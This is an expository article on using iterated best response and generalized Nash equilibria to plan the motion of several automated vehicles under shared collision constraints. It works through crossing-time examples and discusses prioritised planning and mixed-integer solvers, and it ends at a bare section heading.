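# Iterated best response for planning the motion of several vehicles under shared collision constraints

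## Why several automated cars planning at once form a game

Iterated best response is a procedure by which several automated vehicles arrive at compatible driving plans. A plan, or trajectory, is a vehicle's intended positions, speeds and controls over the next few seconds. The vehicles take turns replanning, each treating the others' plans as fixed, until no vehicle can improve its own plan. The method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Khayyat, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints*, point to a large body of work that uses it to plan the motion of vehicles. The vehicles take turns because, unlike on an empty road, the space open to each one depends on where the others will go.

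### One car planning alone

Planning for a single car alone on the road is an ordinary optimisation problem. The planner, the program that chooses the trajectory, looks for the best sequence of controls that the vehicle can carry out and the road allows. *Trajectory Planning for an Articulated Commercial Vehicle using Model Predictive Contouring Control* (2026) gives the usual parts of the problem: an objective to minimise, a model of how the vehicle moves, constraints for road boundaries, comfort and safety, and upper and lower bounds on the vehicle's state and controls.

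Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, use a highway model simple enough to write out. Time runs in steps of length Δ. At step k the car has a position s(k) along the road and a speed v(k), and the planner chooses an acceleration a(k):

s(k+1) = s(k) + Δ · v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + Δ · a(k)

With steps of half a second, a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² moves 5 m during the next step and ends it at 9 m/s. Steering is represented by a lane number, which can change by at most one per step. Speed and acceleration each have a minimum and a maximum. Other planners use more detailed physics, with a heading and a steering angle, but the structure stays the same.

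The cost in this model is a weighted sum, over all steps, of four squared terms: the difference between the car's speed and its desired speed, the distance from its preferred lane, the acceleration, and any lane change. The first term penalizes lost time and the third penalizes discomfort. For a car behind a slow truck, overtaking has a lower cost than staying in the lane if the speed term is weighted heavily, but a higher cost if the lane term is.

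The plan covers only a few seconds, and the car replaces it before completing it. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) describes the standard method, which engineers call receding horizon control or model predictive control. At each time step, the planner computes a sequence of controls, applies the first one, and then solves the problem again from the new situation, so the rest of the plan is provisional. Bhattacharyya, Ard and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Efficient Automated Driving as a GNEP*, ran such a planner ten times a second on a test car.

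### What a second car changes

Now put another car on the road. Käfer and colleagues require two cars in the same lane to keep a minimum distance d at every step:

|s₂(k) − s₁(k)| ≥ d

Suppose the minimum gap d is 10 m and car 2 plans to be at the 80-metre mark at step 6. Car 1 must not be between 70 and 90 m in the same lane at that step. If car 2 replans to be at 95 m instead, the forbidden stretch becomes 85 to 105 m. Car 1 can then no longer plan to be at 92 m, which was allowed before, but it can plan to be at 80 m. Car 2's new plan has changed the set of plans available to car 1, even though car 1's engine and preferences are the same.

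*Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2021) divides the constraints on a vehicle into actuator limits, other limits that concern only that vehicle, such as the edges of the road, and collision avoidance, which all vehicles share. Only collision avoidance links the vehicles' planning problems. Car 1 needs car 2's plan to know which of its own plans are feasible, meaning that they satisfy every constraint, and car 2 needs car 1's. *A generalized Nash equilibrium approach for optimal control problems of autonomous cars* (Dreves and Gerdts, 2017) treats traffic in this way and tests the approach on a crossing with different vehicle models.

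### The formal game

Write xᵢ for the plan of vehicle i and x₋ᵢ for the plans of all the others. Together they make a plan profile. Let X be the set of all profiles that satisfy every constraint, shared and individual, and let Jᵢ be the cost of vehicle i. The planning problems are then, for every vehicle i at once:

minimise Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) over xᵢ, subject to (xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ∈ X

With the other plans fixed, this is again a problem for one vehicle, and its solution is that vehicle's best response: the cheapest feasible plan, given what the others intend. There may be several equally cheap ones. A profile x* in X is a generalized Nash equilibrium if every plan in it is a best response to the rest. In symbols, for every vehicle i,

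Jᵢ(x*ᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) for every xᵢ with (xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ∈ X

At an equilibrium, no vehicle can lower its cost by making a feasible change to its own plan alone. Two vehicles might still both lower their costs by changing their plans together.

In the games John Nash described in 1950, each player chooses from a fixed set of options, and the other players affect only the cost of each option. In a generalized Nash game, the options available to each player also depend on what the others choose. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, trace this version to a 1952 paper by Gérard Debreu and to the model of an economy that he and Kenneth Arrow published two years later. In that model, what a household can buy depends on prices and on the profits of firms. The highway game of Käfer and colleagues is almost the reverse of Nash's original, because they assume that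 each vehicle's cost depends only on its own plan and that the vehicles affect one another only by limiting each other's options. Khayyat and colleagues make the same assumption for city traffic and remark that it would not suit racing, where a driver also gains by slowing a rival down.

A modeller can turn the second kind of game back into the first by allowing cars to overlap in the model and penalizing it heavily. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this. Each car picks from a fixed list of candidate trajectories, and a collision or near miss lowers a trajectory's score. Khayyat and colleagues point out that such a penalty must grow without limit to ensure that cars avoid each other. A hard constraint rules out a collision no matter how much time it would save.

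Some economists have denied that the generalized version is a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote Tatsuro Ichiishi, who called it a "pseudo-game" in 1983 because each player must know the others' strategies to know which of his own are possible. If everyone chooses simultaneously, nothing guarantees that the choices are compatible. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that the model is useful for describing behaviour and designing rules, and that players need not choose simultaneously, since other arrangements can ensure that the constraints hold. This reply is convincing for traffic because cars can announce plans and revise them before acting. Käfer and colleagues, for example, start iterated best response from a feasible profile and then change one plan at a time.

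Game theorists call this a "non-cooperative" game. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, the term means that the model treats the individual vehicle as its unit, rather than a group, and it does not imply hostility. Khayyat and colleagues describe the drivers as "self-interested, yet not adversarial"; nobody wants to collide. *A Mixed-Logical-Dynamical model for Automated Driving on highways* (2018) describes road users as "selfish", but each must still pursue its own goal without compromising the safety of all.

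### Two cars at a crossing

The smallest useful case has two cars that approach an unsignalled crossing on different roads. Each plan shrinks to a single number, the time in seconds at which the car crosses. Car 1 crosses at t₁ and car 2 at t₂. Their costs are

J₁ = (t₁ − 5)² and J₂ = (t₂ − 5.5)²

and the shared constraint is

|t₁ − t₂| ≥ 2

Alone, car 1 would cross after 5 seconds. Crossing sooner would take harder acceleration and crossing later would waste time, so the cost rises in both directions, to 1 at one second off and 4 at two seconds off. Car 2's preferred time is 5.5 seconds. *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses a direct counterpart of the constraint, a minimum time headway between any two connected cars that cross the same conflict point.

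The preferred times are half a second apart, so the cars cannot both have them. If car 1 crosses at 5, car 2 can cross at 3 or earlier, or at 7 or later. Its penalty is 6.25 at 3 and 2.25 at 7, so 7 is its best response. If car 2 crosses at 7, car 1 can cross at 5 or earlier, or at 9 or later, and its best response is 5, where its penalty is zero. Each time is a best response to the other, so (5, 7) is a generalized Nash equilibrium, though not the only one. The profile (4.5, 7) is also feasible, but it is not an equilibrium because car 1 could reduce its penalty by 0.25 by crossing half a second later.

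Facchinei and Kanzow illustrate their theory with a very similar game, in which two players with one variable and a quadratic cost each share the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Unlike the crossing game, theirs has a convex set of feasible profiles, so any mixture of two feasible profiles is also feasible. At the crossing, the profiles (5, 7) and (7, 5) both respect the gap, but their average, (6, 6), is a collision. The feasible set there falls into two pieces, one for each order in which the cars can pass. Traffic usually falls outside the convex case, for which a much more complete theory exists. Facchinei and Kanzow remark that this case is likely to occur in practice only when the shared constraints are linear.

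### Fixed forecasts and central control

Many planners avoid the game by forecasting how the other cars will move and treating them as moving obstacles whose paths are fixed. Suppose both cars at the crossing do this, each expecting the other at its preferred time. Car 1 expects car 2 at 5.5, so it must cross by 3.5 or wait until 7.5, and 3.5 has the lower cost. Car 2 expects car 1 at 5 and chooses 7. The outcome (3.5, 7) is safe, but it leaves a gap of 3.5 seconds when only 2 are needed, and the two costs add up to 4.5, against 2.25 at (5, 7). If car 1 were unable to reach the crossing within 4 seconds, it would wait until 7.5, and the two cars would arrive half a second apart because each had planned around a time that the other had abandoned.

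In dense traffic, the more common failure is that the car gets stuck. Evens and colleagues describe cars that cannot merge or cross a congested junction, even though workable manoeuvres may exist, because the planner ignores how other drivers will react. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

The size of this loss depends on the traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues compared two planners that used the same generator of candidate manoeuvres. One ranked the candidates against constant-speed forecasts, while the other used iterated best response to let the surrounding cars' predicted plans change in reply. In 30 simulated lane-change scenarios, with traffic trained to react somewhat as people do, iterated best response raised the driving score from 63.4 to 70.0. On two sets of mostly routine scenarios, the score fell from 88.5 to 87.4 and from 89.5 to 86.5. The second planner also used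 a learned predictor, so the gain in the lane changes may not come from the game alone. Still, the results fit the theory, which predicts that modelling replies helps when a manoeuvre depends on another car making room.

Alternatively, one computer could plan for every car and minimise the total cost over X. At the crossing it would choose 4.25 and 6.25, for a total of 1.125, half the total at (5, 7). Car 1 would not move from 5 to 4.25 by itself, because leaving 5 raises its own cost. Central planning therefore needs access to every vehicle's costs, and every vehicle must follow the plan. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that methods which optimise all trajectories jointly often assume this compliance and drive overconfidently as a result.

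A central computer can also calculate an equilibrium and impose it. Facchinei and Kanzow give the example of telephone lines bundled in one cable, where "no one is really playing a game" because a single decision maker sets the transmission power of every line to its equilibrium value.

### Who computes the equilibrium

The same equations apply to two different situations on the road. In one, all the cars involved are automated and send each other their plans by radio. Each car then solves only its own problem, holding the plans it has received fixed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with four cars that had to get around a slow vehicle. One was a real Mazda on a test track and the other three were simulated. Compared with a planner that had to forecast its neighbours' motion, this approach cut the Mazda's fuel use by about 26% in two of the four set-ups and by 4% in a third. In the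 fourth, the Mazda used 12% more fuel at first, but about 5% less after retuning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the savings to more accurate knowledge of where the neighbours would be, so the experiment is evidence for sharing plans at least as much as for treating the problem as a game.

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues isolated that effect in simulated motorway traffic in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2025). When cars received each other's intended motions instead of assuming constant speeds, the success rate of coordinated lane changes rose from 57% to 85%, and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. These figures are close to a best case, because the "shared" plans came from the same motion models that drove the simulated cars. The messages are partly standardised. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating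 Service* (2023) defines messages for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) describes the corresponding standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, as still in progress.

In the other situation, a single automated car drives among people who don't communicate their plans. Its planner assigns costs and constraints to the other drivers, solves everyone's planning problem on its own computer, and carries out only its own part of the solution. Evens and colleagues assume that a human driver minimises a cost of known form, and they estimate its parameters from the way the person drives. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested an automated Renault Zoé on a track opposite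 a human driver, with both cars turning left across each other's path. In one scenario, the planner predicted that the person would clear the crossing first. The human-driven car left the contested area after about 5.9 seconds, and the Zoé, which had slowed to about 2 m/s without stopping, crossed at about 6.8 seconds. Naidja and colleagues used a different algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, to search for the equilibrium. They tested no rival planner on the track, so the trial shows that a car can solve such a game while driving, but not whether doing so makes it drive better.

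For the two cars at the crossing, these situations differ in where the number 7 comes from. If the cars are connected, car 2 has transmitted it. A lone automated car has instead calculated it for the other driver, who hasn't agreed to anything, so the two-second gap depends on that driver waiting.

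## The procedure: cars replan one at a time against the others' current plans

Whether car 2's crossing time arrives by radio or car 1 calculates it on board, the same short loop can produce it. Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone (2011), in *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games*, write the loop down for any game in which the players limit one another's options. Fabiani and Grammatico (2020), in *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer Potential Game*, apply it to cars on a multi-lane highway and add a threshold ε, the smallest saving for which a car changes its plan. The steps are:

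1. Find a feasible profile x.
2. Choose a car i.
3. Hold the other plans x₋ᵢ fixed and solve car i's own problem, which gives its best response yᵢ, with (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ∈ X.
4. If the solution costs car i at least ε less than its current plan, replace xᵢ with it and send the new plan to the other cars. Otherwise keep xᵢ.
5. Stop if every car has had a turn since the last change. Otherwise return to step 2.

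Suppose the two cars at the crossing start with times (4, 8), in seconds, and car 1 replans first. Car 2's time of 8 leaves car 1 free to cross at its preferred time, so car 1 moves from 4 to 5 and its cost falls from 1 to 0. Car 2 then moves from 8 to 7, which cuts its cost from 6.25 to 2.25. This completes one sweep, a round in which every car has had a turn. In the next sweep neither car can improve, so the loop stops at the equilibrium (5, 7).

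The stopping test in step 5 checks every car against the same profile. If no car can lower its cost by ε or more, the profile is an ε-equilibrium by definition. Käfer and colleagues use a test that takes less computation, stopping when the sum of all costs changes by less than a tolerance during one sweep. This guarantees slightly less, because a tiny change by the last car in the sweep can make a much better plan available to a car that has already had its turn. They suggest checking each car's regret instead, which is the amount it could lower its cost by switching to its best response.

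Step 3 does not have to find the lowest-cost plan. In *Game theoretic controller synthesis for multi-robot motion planning Part I* (Zhu, Otte and colleagues, 2014), each robot builds a graph of the states it can reach, adding one random sample per round. The robots then take turns switching to a lower-cost collision-free path in their own graphs, if there is one, and announcing it to the others. A robot starts taking turns once its graph contains a path to its goal. These are better responses rather than best responses, and the paths keep improving as long as there is computing time.

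### Whose turn it is

In step 2, the cars usually replan in a fixed order, which engineers call Gauss-Seidel updating after a method for solving systems of equations. Each car plans against the new plans of the cars before it in the order and the old plans of the cars after it. Fabiani and Grammatico let the car furthest ahead go first. If two cars are level, the faster one goes first, and if their speeds are also equal, the one in the higher-numbered lane does.

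Fabiani and Grammatico also describe a version, called Gauss-Southwell, that updates one selected car per step. In numerical optimisation, that name usually refers to a rule that picks the variable promising the largest improvement. Applying the rule strictly to cars would mean computing every car's best response just to choose which one to update, so most of that computation would be wasted. Fabiani and Grammatico leave the selection rule open, subject to conditions on the sequence of choices. They tested this version on nine simulated cars, three abreast, each with a randomly chosen target lane and speed. The cars reached an ε-equilibrium after 27 updates of about 70 milliseconds each, or roughly two seconds in total. Li and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Path Planning Games*, also update one robot at a time. Their runs with two and three robots all converged, though they guarantee an equilibrium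 only if the process converges.

In simultaneous, or Jacobi, updating, every car replans at once against the old plans, which is faster if the cars compute in parallel. If nine cars need 70 milliseconds each, a sweep takes 630 milliseconds in turn but 70 in parallel. The table shows what each rule does at the crossing, starting from (4, 8).

| Step | In turn, car 1 first | Car with the most to gain | Both at once |
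|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 8) | (4, 6) | (5, 6), gap too small |
| 2 | (5, 7) | (4, 6), no change | (4, 7) |
| 3 | (5, 7), no change | | (5, 6), gap too small |

If the cars replan one at a time, they reach an equilibrium whichever goes first, but the two orders lead to different equilibria. They don't reach an equilibrium if both replan at once.

### Why one change at a time is safe

Fabiani and Grammatico prove by induction that updating in turn never produces an unsafe profile. The starting profile is in X by step 1. Suppose the current profile x is in X when car i's turn comes. If the car keeps its plan, the profile is still x. If it adopts a new plan yᵢ, the new profile is (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), since no other car has changed its plan, and step 3 allows only plans that keep this profile in X. The profile is in X after the turn in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the next turn.

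The proof assumes only that the new plan is feasible, so it also covers better responses that are not optimal and plans from a solver that ran out of time, provided they satisfy the constraints. A car always has a feasible plan available when its turn comes, because its current plan is feasible.

A planner can thus interrupt the loop after any turn and still have a safe plan for every car. If each car's cost depends only on its own plan, no car is worse off than at the start, because its cost changes only on its own turn and never rises. For example, stopping after one turn from (4, 8) leaves the cars at (5, 8). Car 2 then crosses a second later than it needs to, but the three-second gap is safe.

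The proof relies on nobody else having moved, so it fails when the cars update simultaneously. From (4, 8), car 1 chooses 5 because car 2 is at 8, and car 2 chooses 6 because car 1 is at 4. Either move alone would be safe, giving (5, 8) or (4, 6), but together they give (5, 6), where the cars are only one second apart. Car 1 now has to avoid 6 and retreats to 4, while car 2 has to avoid 5 and retreats to 7. The gap at (4, 7) is one second longer than necessary, so both cars move one second closer and return to (5, 6). The cars alternate between these two profiles forever, although (5, 6) violates the two-second gap and neither profile is an equilibrium.

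A lost message can cause the same problem even when the cars take turns. Suppose car 2 moves from 8 to 6 while car 1 is at 4, but car 1 never receives the new time. On its next turn, car 1 plans against 8 and moves to 5, which again gives (5, 6). Fabiani and Grammatico rule this out by assuming that the cars exchange plans without delay or loss.

Some vehicles can safely plan at the same time. Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee (2025), in *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, link two vehicles only if the regions they can reach within the planning horizon overlap. Vehicles without a link can plan in parallel because they cannot collide within that horizon. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) also lets some linked vehicles plan in parallel, even though their predictions of one another may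 then be wrong. It restores safety with reachability analysis, which computes everywhere a vehicle could be at a given time. A car then has less room to move, because it must avoid all those places instead of a single planned path.

### Where the first profile comes from

The induction needs a feasible starting profile. Käfer and colleagues list one among the inputs of their algorithm, so it has to be supplied before the algorithm runs.

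Braking is the obvious candidate for an initial plan. If all the cars in a lane slow down in a coordinated way, their plans may be slow but compatible. In one simulation by Fabiani and Grammatico, a car joining a platoon starts with a plan to decelerate, and the loop improves the plan until the car merges. Braking doesn't always work, though. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 10 metres from the crossing, it stops 2.5 metres into it.

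Cars that replan continually can also start from the solution from the previous cycle. They drop the step they have just driven and add a new one at the end. The old steps are still compatible if every car has followed its plan and no new road user has appeared, but the added step may not be. Scheffe and colleagues make every plan end in a complete stop, so during the added step the cars stand still in separate places and can't hit one another. If a car's planner finds nothing better, the car continues with its old plan.

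At the first cycle, or after a surprise, there may be no old plan to shift. The planner then has to find a feasible profile from nothing, which can be as hard as planning for all the cars jointly. Suppose that, because of limits on acceleration and braking, car 1 can cross only between 4.8 and 6 seconds, and car 2 only between 5 and 6.9:

t₁ ∈ [4.8, 6] and t₂ ∈ [5, 6.9]

Car 2 cannot go first, because car 1 would then have to wait until at least 7. So car 1 must go first, no later than 4.9, with car 2 at least two seconds behind it. The feasible set has shrunk to a small triangle with corners at (4.8, 6.8), (4.8, 6.9) and (4.9, 6.9). Iterated best response works if it starts in this triangle. For example, the cars would stay at (4.8, 6.8), which is already an equilibrium. But the procedure has no step for finding a starting point in the triangle.

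For two numbers, subtraction is enough to check whether X contains anything, but in general the check involves every car's constraints at once. Čáp, Novák and colleagues (2014) note in *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* that deciding whether several discs can all reach their goals among polygonal obstacles is strongly NP-hard, and that the problem is PSPACE-hard for rectangles in an empty room. No known method for either problem stays fast in the worst case as the number of objects grows. Ordinary traffic is usually easier than the worst case, and a car that plans a few seconds ahead needs only a safe plan, not a complete route to its destination.

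### Planning once, in order of priority

Prioritised planning, a well-known method that Michael Erdmann and Tomás Lozano-Pérez introduced in 1987, needs no starting profile. It ranks the vehicles, and the highest-ranked one plans as if it were alone. Each of the others then plans around the trajectories of those ranked above it and ignores those below. After one pass every vehicle has a plan, unless one can't find a trajectory that avoids those already planned.

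When the pass succeeds and each car's cost depends only on its own plan, the result is already a generalized Nash equilibrium. Each car has chosen its lowest-cost plan given the plans of the cars ranked above it. The cars ranked below it add constraints, which can only remove options, but they have planned around its chosen plan, so that plan remains available and is still its best response. At the original crossing, without the narrow time windows, ranking car 1 first gives (5, 7) and ranking car 2 first gives (3.5, 5.5), and further sweeps would change neither. Repeated turns are useful when costs depend on the other cars' plans, when the solver returns only approximate solutions, or when the starting profile did not come from such a pass.

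With the narrow windows, the pass fails whichever car is ranked first. If car 1 is first, it crosses at 5, and car 2 would have to wait until 7, just after its window closes at 6.9. If car 2 is first, it crosses at 5.5, and car 1 can reach neither 3.5 nor 7.5. Crossing at 4.8 for car 1 and 6.8 for car 2 would work, but it requires car 1 to cross 0.2 seconds early to make room for car 2, which car 1 ignores when it plans.

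Čáp and colleagues trace failures among mobile robots to two kinds of blockage. A higher-ranked robot may stop at its goal across the only way through, or it may run over a lower-ranked robot that has no way of escaping. They prove that a solution exists if every robot has a path to its goal that avoids

- the starting positions of all robots ranked below it, and
- the goals of all robots ranked above it.

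The proof constructs a solution in which each robot waits at its start until all the higher-ranked robots have reached their goals, and then follows its own path around them. The waiting robot is not hit, because the higher-ranked robots avoid its starting position.

Moving one robot at a time would be very slow, so Čáp and colleagues use the idea to revise the planner. Each robot chooses its best trajectory that avoids the trajectories of higher-ranked robots and the starting positions of lower-ranked ones. Under the condition above, this planner always succeeds if the single-robot search finds a trajectory whenever one exists. Some sites meet the condition under any ranking. They give the example of a road network with parking spaces, which qualifies because a car can drive between any two spaces without crossing a third.

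The simulations had up to 60 robots in a hall, an office corridor and a warehouse. When the robots travelled between well-placed endpoints, the revised planner solved every task, while the classical one failed on some. With random starts and goals, the revised planner solved fewer tasks than the classical one. The revised planner treats a starting position as an obstacle for the entire plan, even if the robot there would leave long before another robot needed the space.

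The guarantee doesn't carry over easily to moving traffic. The robots in the proof have a maximum speed but no limit on acceleration, and they can wait at their starts as long as necessary. A car that is too close to a crossing to stop can't wait. In the example, if car 2 could wait, t₂ would no longer have an upper limit of 6.9, and car 2 could respond to 5 with 7. Čáp and colleagues had the same difficulty with a team of unmanned aircraft. Because the aircraft could receive new tasks anywhere in the air, the researchers could not guarantee the condition and went back to the classical planner.

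*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) examines how much depends on the ranking when agents move in steps on a graph. Some solvable problems fail under every fixed ranking, and others work under only one. Even the right ranking may not be enough, because an agent with two equally short paths can choose the one that blocks a lower-ranked agent. When some rankings do succeed, it's still possible that none gives the lowest total travel time. In one of the paper's examples the optimum is 48 steps, and no ranking achieves less than 49. The gap is larger at the original crossing, where both rankings have twice the total cost of the central plan (4.25, 6.25), which is also an equilibrium.

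Ma and colleagues also state that any ranking works if every agent can wait at its start and goal without blocking the others. In their proof, lower-ranked agents wait at their starts, which works only if higher-ranked agents avoid those places. Čáp and colleagues enforce this rule, and the failures of their classical planner suggest that it is necessary.

Trying every ranking soon becomes impossible. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) gives the number of rankings as n! for n robots, which is more than 3.6 million for ten. Ma and colleagues avoid trying them all with a planner that starts without a ranking. When two paths collide, it tries ranking one of the two agents above the other, and backtracks if that yields no solution. Scheffe and colleagues point out that the order matters only within pairs that interact. If five cars drive in a line and each interacts only with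 its neighbours, there are 16 distinct rankings instead of 120.

Some researchers use priority to mean the order in which vehicles pass through a crossing, rather than the order in which they plan. According to *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013), a planner that knows the passing order can find safe trajectories within the vehicles' physical limits. If a vehicle drifts from its trajectory without violating the order, the planner can replan from its new position. The paper leaves open how to assign the order in dense traffic without creating a deadlock, in which vehicles block one another.

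Road vehicles replan often, so their ranking can change as they drive. *Optimization-based Motion Planning in Virtual Driving Scenarios* (2018) proposes a priority list that adapts to the driving situation. Scheffe and colleagues prove that a variable ranking can solve every problem a fixed one can, since it may stay the same, and that swapping two vehicles' ranks at the right moment solves some problems that no fixed ranking can. But no schedule of rankings solves every problem, because the top-ranked vehicle always takes its own best option, even when a solution requires it to give way.

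Changing the ranking also has a drawback, because a car may already have braked for a higher-ranked vehicle that must now give way to it. Scheffe and colleagues therefore change the ranking only when a comparison favours the change. In an ordinary pass, most vehicles are idle while they wait for higher-ranked vehicles to plan. The researchers' method uses this time to work on other rankings. If the vehicles form three groups that must plan one after another, the vehicles can evaluate three rankings in about the time of one, and then adopt the ranking with the lowest total cost.

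Scheffe and colleagues tested this in 50 random scenarios on a simulated road network with a crossing, a highway and ramps. With five or ten vehicles, the total cost was within 1% of the cost under the best possible ranking. With 20 vehicles, 86% of the scenarios ran without a deadlock, compared with 54% under a fixed ranking and 60% when the ranking changed at random. In the remaining 14%, the vehicles were safe because their old plans ended in a stop, but prioritised planning could not get them moving again.

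## How each car solves its own planning problem

Iterated best response and prioritised planning both replace one problem for many cars with a series of single-car problems. Each single-car problem is still hard because the car must choose whether to pass ahead of or behind each other car, and on the left or the right, and each choice leads to a different best plan.

### Why the feasible plans fall into separate pieces

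Suppose car 2 has announced that it will go through the crossing at 5.5 seconds. Car 1's best time is 3.5 seconds if it goes first, with a cost of 2.25, and 7.5 seconds if it goes second, with a cost of 6.25. Its best response is therefore to cross at 3.5 seconds.

A local solver, a common kind of program, starts from a guess and keeps making small changes that lower the objective without breaking a constraint. It can miss the better time. If it starts at 8 seconds, it moves to 7.5 and stops, because any slightly earlier time would leave too small a gap. The better time is on the other side of a four-second stretch of forbidden times.

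Iterated best response does not correct this error. From the profile (8, 5.5), the local solver moves car 1 to 7.5, and car 2 stays at 5.5, its preferred time. In the next sweep neither car changes its plan, so the loop stops. But (7.5, 5.5) is not an equilibrium, because car 1 could cross at 3.5 instead, so its regret is 4.

The split also means that a small change in one car's plan can cause a large change in the other's best response. If car 2 crosses at 4.9 seconds, car 1 does best to go second, at 6.9 seconds. If car 2 crosses just 0.2 seconds later, at 5.1 seconds, car 1 does best to go first, at 3.1 seconds, which is 3.8 seconds earlier than before.

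*Partitioning of the Free Space-Time for On-Road Navigation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Altché and de La Fortelle, 2018) gives the example of a car behind a slower one while a third car uses the lane beside them. The first car can stay behind, overtake before the third car passes, or overtake afterwards. Each option contains infinitely many plans with different speeds and exact positions.

Mathematicians call such a family a homotopy class. Two paths with the same start and end belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without touching an obstacle. Driving plans fit this definition imperfectly, because a plan for the next few seconds has no fixed end. A plan to pass an obstacle on the left could shrink until the car stays behind the obstacle, and then grow into a plan to pass on the right. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore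 attributes the difficulty of switching sides to the solver. The plans in between have a higher cost, and a solver that follows the slope of the cost function will not go through them.

Altché and de La Fortelle make the choice explicit by dividing the road around each of the other cars into four regions: front, left, behind and right. With N other cars, a straight piece of road has up to 4ᴺ cells at any moment, one for each combination of regions. Many cells are empty; in the example with two other cars, the edges of the road rule out all but four of the sixteen. A manoeuvre is a sequence of cells, one per time step. The best plan overall is the one with the lowest objective value among the best plans for each manoeuvre.

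Finding the best plan for one manoeuvre is comparatively easy. Each cell is convex, so if the equations of motion are linear and the cost is a convex quadratic function, the problem within a sequence of cells is a convex quadratic program. In such a problem, a plan that no small change can improve is optimal, so a local solver gives the exact answer. Altché and de La Fortelle prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of obstacles and time steps. The whole problem is hard because there are so many manoeuvres.

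Different manoeuvres can also have very similar costs. In a test of the overtaking example, the lowest-cost plan was to overtake before the third car passed, at a cost of 13.58. Altché and de La Fortelle then excluded manoeuvres that the car would have had to begin in less than a second. The best remaining plan had a cost of 13.89, about 2% higher, although the car drove quite differently.

### Choosing with binary variables

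Mixed-integer programming handles the choice of manoeuvre by adding variables that must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1. At the crossing, a single variable h is enough: it is 0 if car 1 goes first and 1 if car 2 does. If car 2 crosses at 5.5 and car 1 can cross at any time between 0 and 10, car 1's constraints are

t₁ ≤ 3.5 + 12h

t₁ ≥ 7.5 − 12(1 − h)

With h = 0, the upper line requires t₁ ≤ 3.5, while the lower line requires only t₁ ≥ −4.5, which is always true. With h = 1, the lower line requires t₁ ≥ 7.5, and the upper line has no effect. The number 12 is a big-M constant, which is large enough to switch off whichever constraint does not apply.

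The usual way to solve such a problem is branch and bound. The solver first lets h take any value between 0 and 1. With h = ½, the constraints only require t₁ to lie between 1.5 and 9.5, so the solver picks t₁ = 5, which has a cost of 0. This is only half a second from car 2's time, so it can't be used as a plan, but it proves that no plan can have a cost below 0. The solver then splits the problem in two. The lowest cost is 2.25 with h = 0 and 6.25 with h = 1, so the solver chooses the h = 0 solution, t₁ = 3.5.

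The solver fixes the hundreds of binary variables one at a time, building a tree of partial choices. It drops a branch when the branch's relaxed cost exceeds the cost of a complete plan it has already found. If it runs out of time, the lowest bound among the open branches still limits how much any other plan could lower the cost. Knowing this maximum error in the car's response is useful because the result of the best-response loop depends on regret.

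The search tree grows exponentially in the worst case, but traffic problems are often manageable. In *Real-time Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Vehicle Decision Making and Motion Planning*, Quirynen, Safaoui and Di Cairano (2023) surround each of the other vehicles with a rectangle that the car must stay out of. Binary variables record whether the car is behind the rectangle, ahead of it, or to one side at each step. Their planner uses constant-speed forecasts of the other vehicles, whereas iterated best response would use those vehicles' current plans. The optimisation problem has the same form in both cases.

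Quirynen and colleagues tested eight scenarios, including overtaking, merging and turning at junctions, with two to four obstacles and plans of 15 one-second steps. Each problem had between 150 and 270 binary variables. On a computer made for testing automotive software, the average solution took 76 milliseconds. The slowest took 774 milliseconds, in a scenario where the average was 100. Every solution finished within the one second allowed between plans, but a car using iterated best response would need several solutions in that time.

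Altché and de La Fortelle compared their method, which searches the sequences of cells one by one, with a mixed-integer solver on the overtaking example. Both found the same best plan, but the solver took 14 milliseconds and their method took 28. They suggest this is probably because the solver can use the car's equations of motion to guide its search. The advantage of their method is that it can discard risky manoeuvres before optimising them.

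The choice of binary variables matters as well. Khayyat and colleagues assume that each vehicle follows a known path and plans only its speed. For two vehicles whose paths cross, they plot the progress of one against the progress of the other. The combinations that would cause a collision form one region of this plot, and a joint plan is a curve that passes below or above the region, depending on which vehicle goes first. A straightforward model uses binary variables to set, at every time step, which side of the region applies. Khayyat and colleagues add one more variable per pair of vehicles for the passing order and tie the choices at all time steps to it.

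The problem then has more variables, but computing time fell by 78% on average in their roundabout scenarios, because fixing one passing order rules out many combinations at every step. They solved for all the vehicles together, but the same variables would work for one car whose neighbours' plans are fixed.

### A highway model with lanes and indicators

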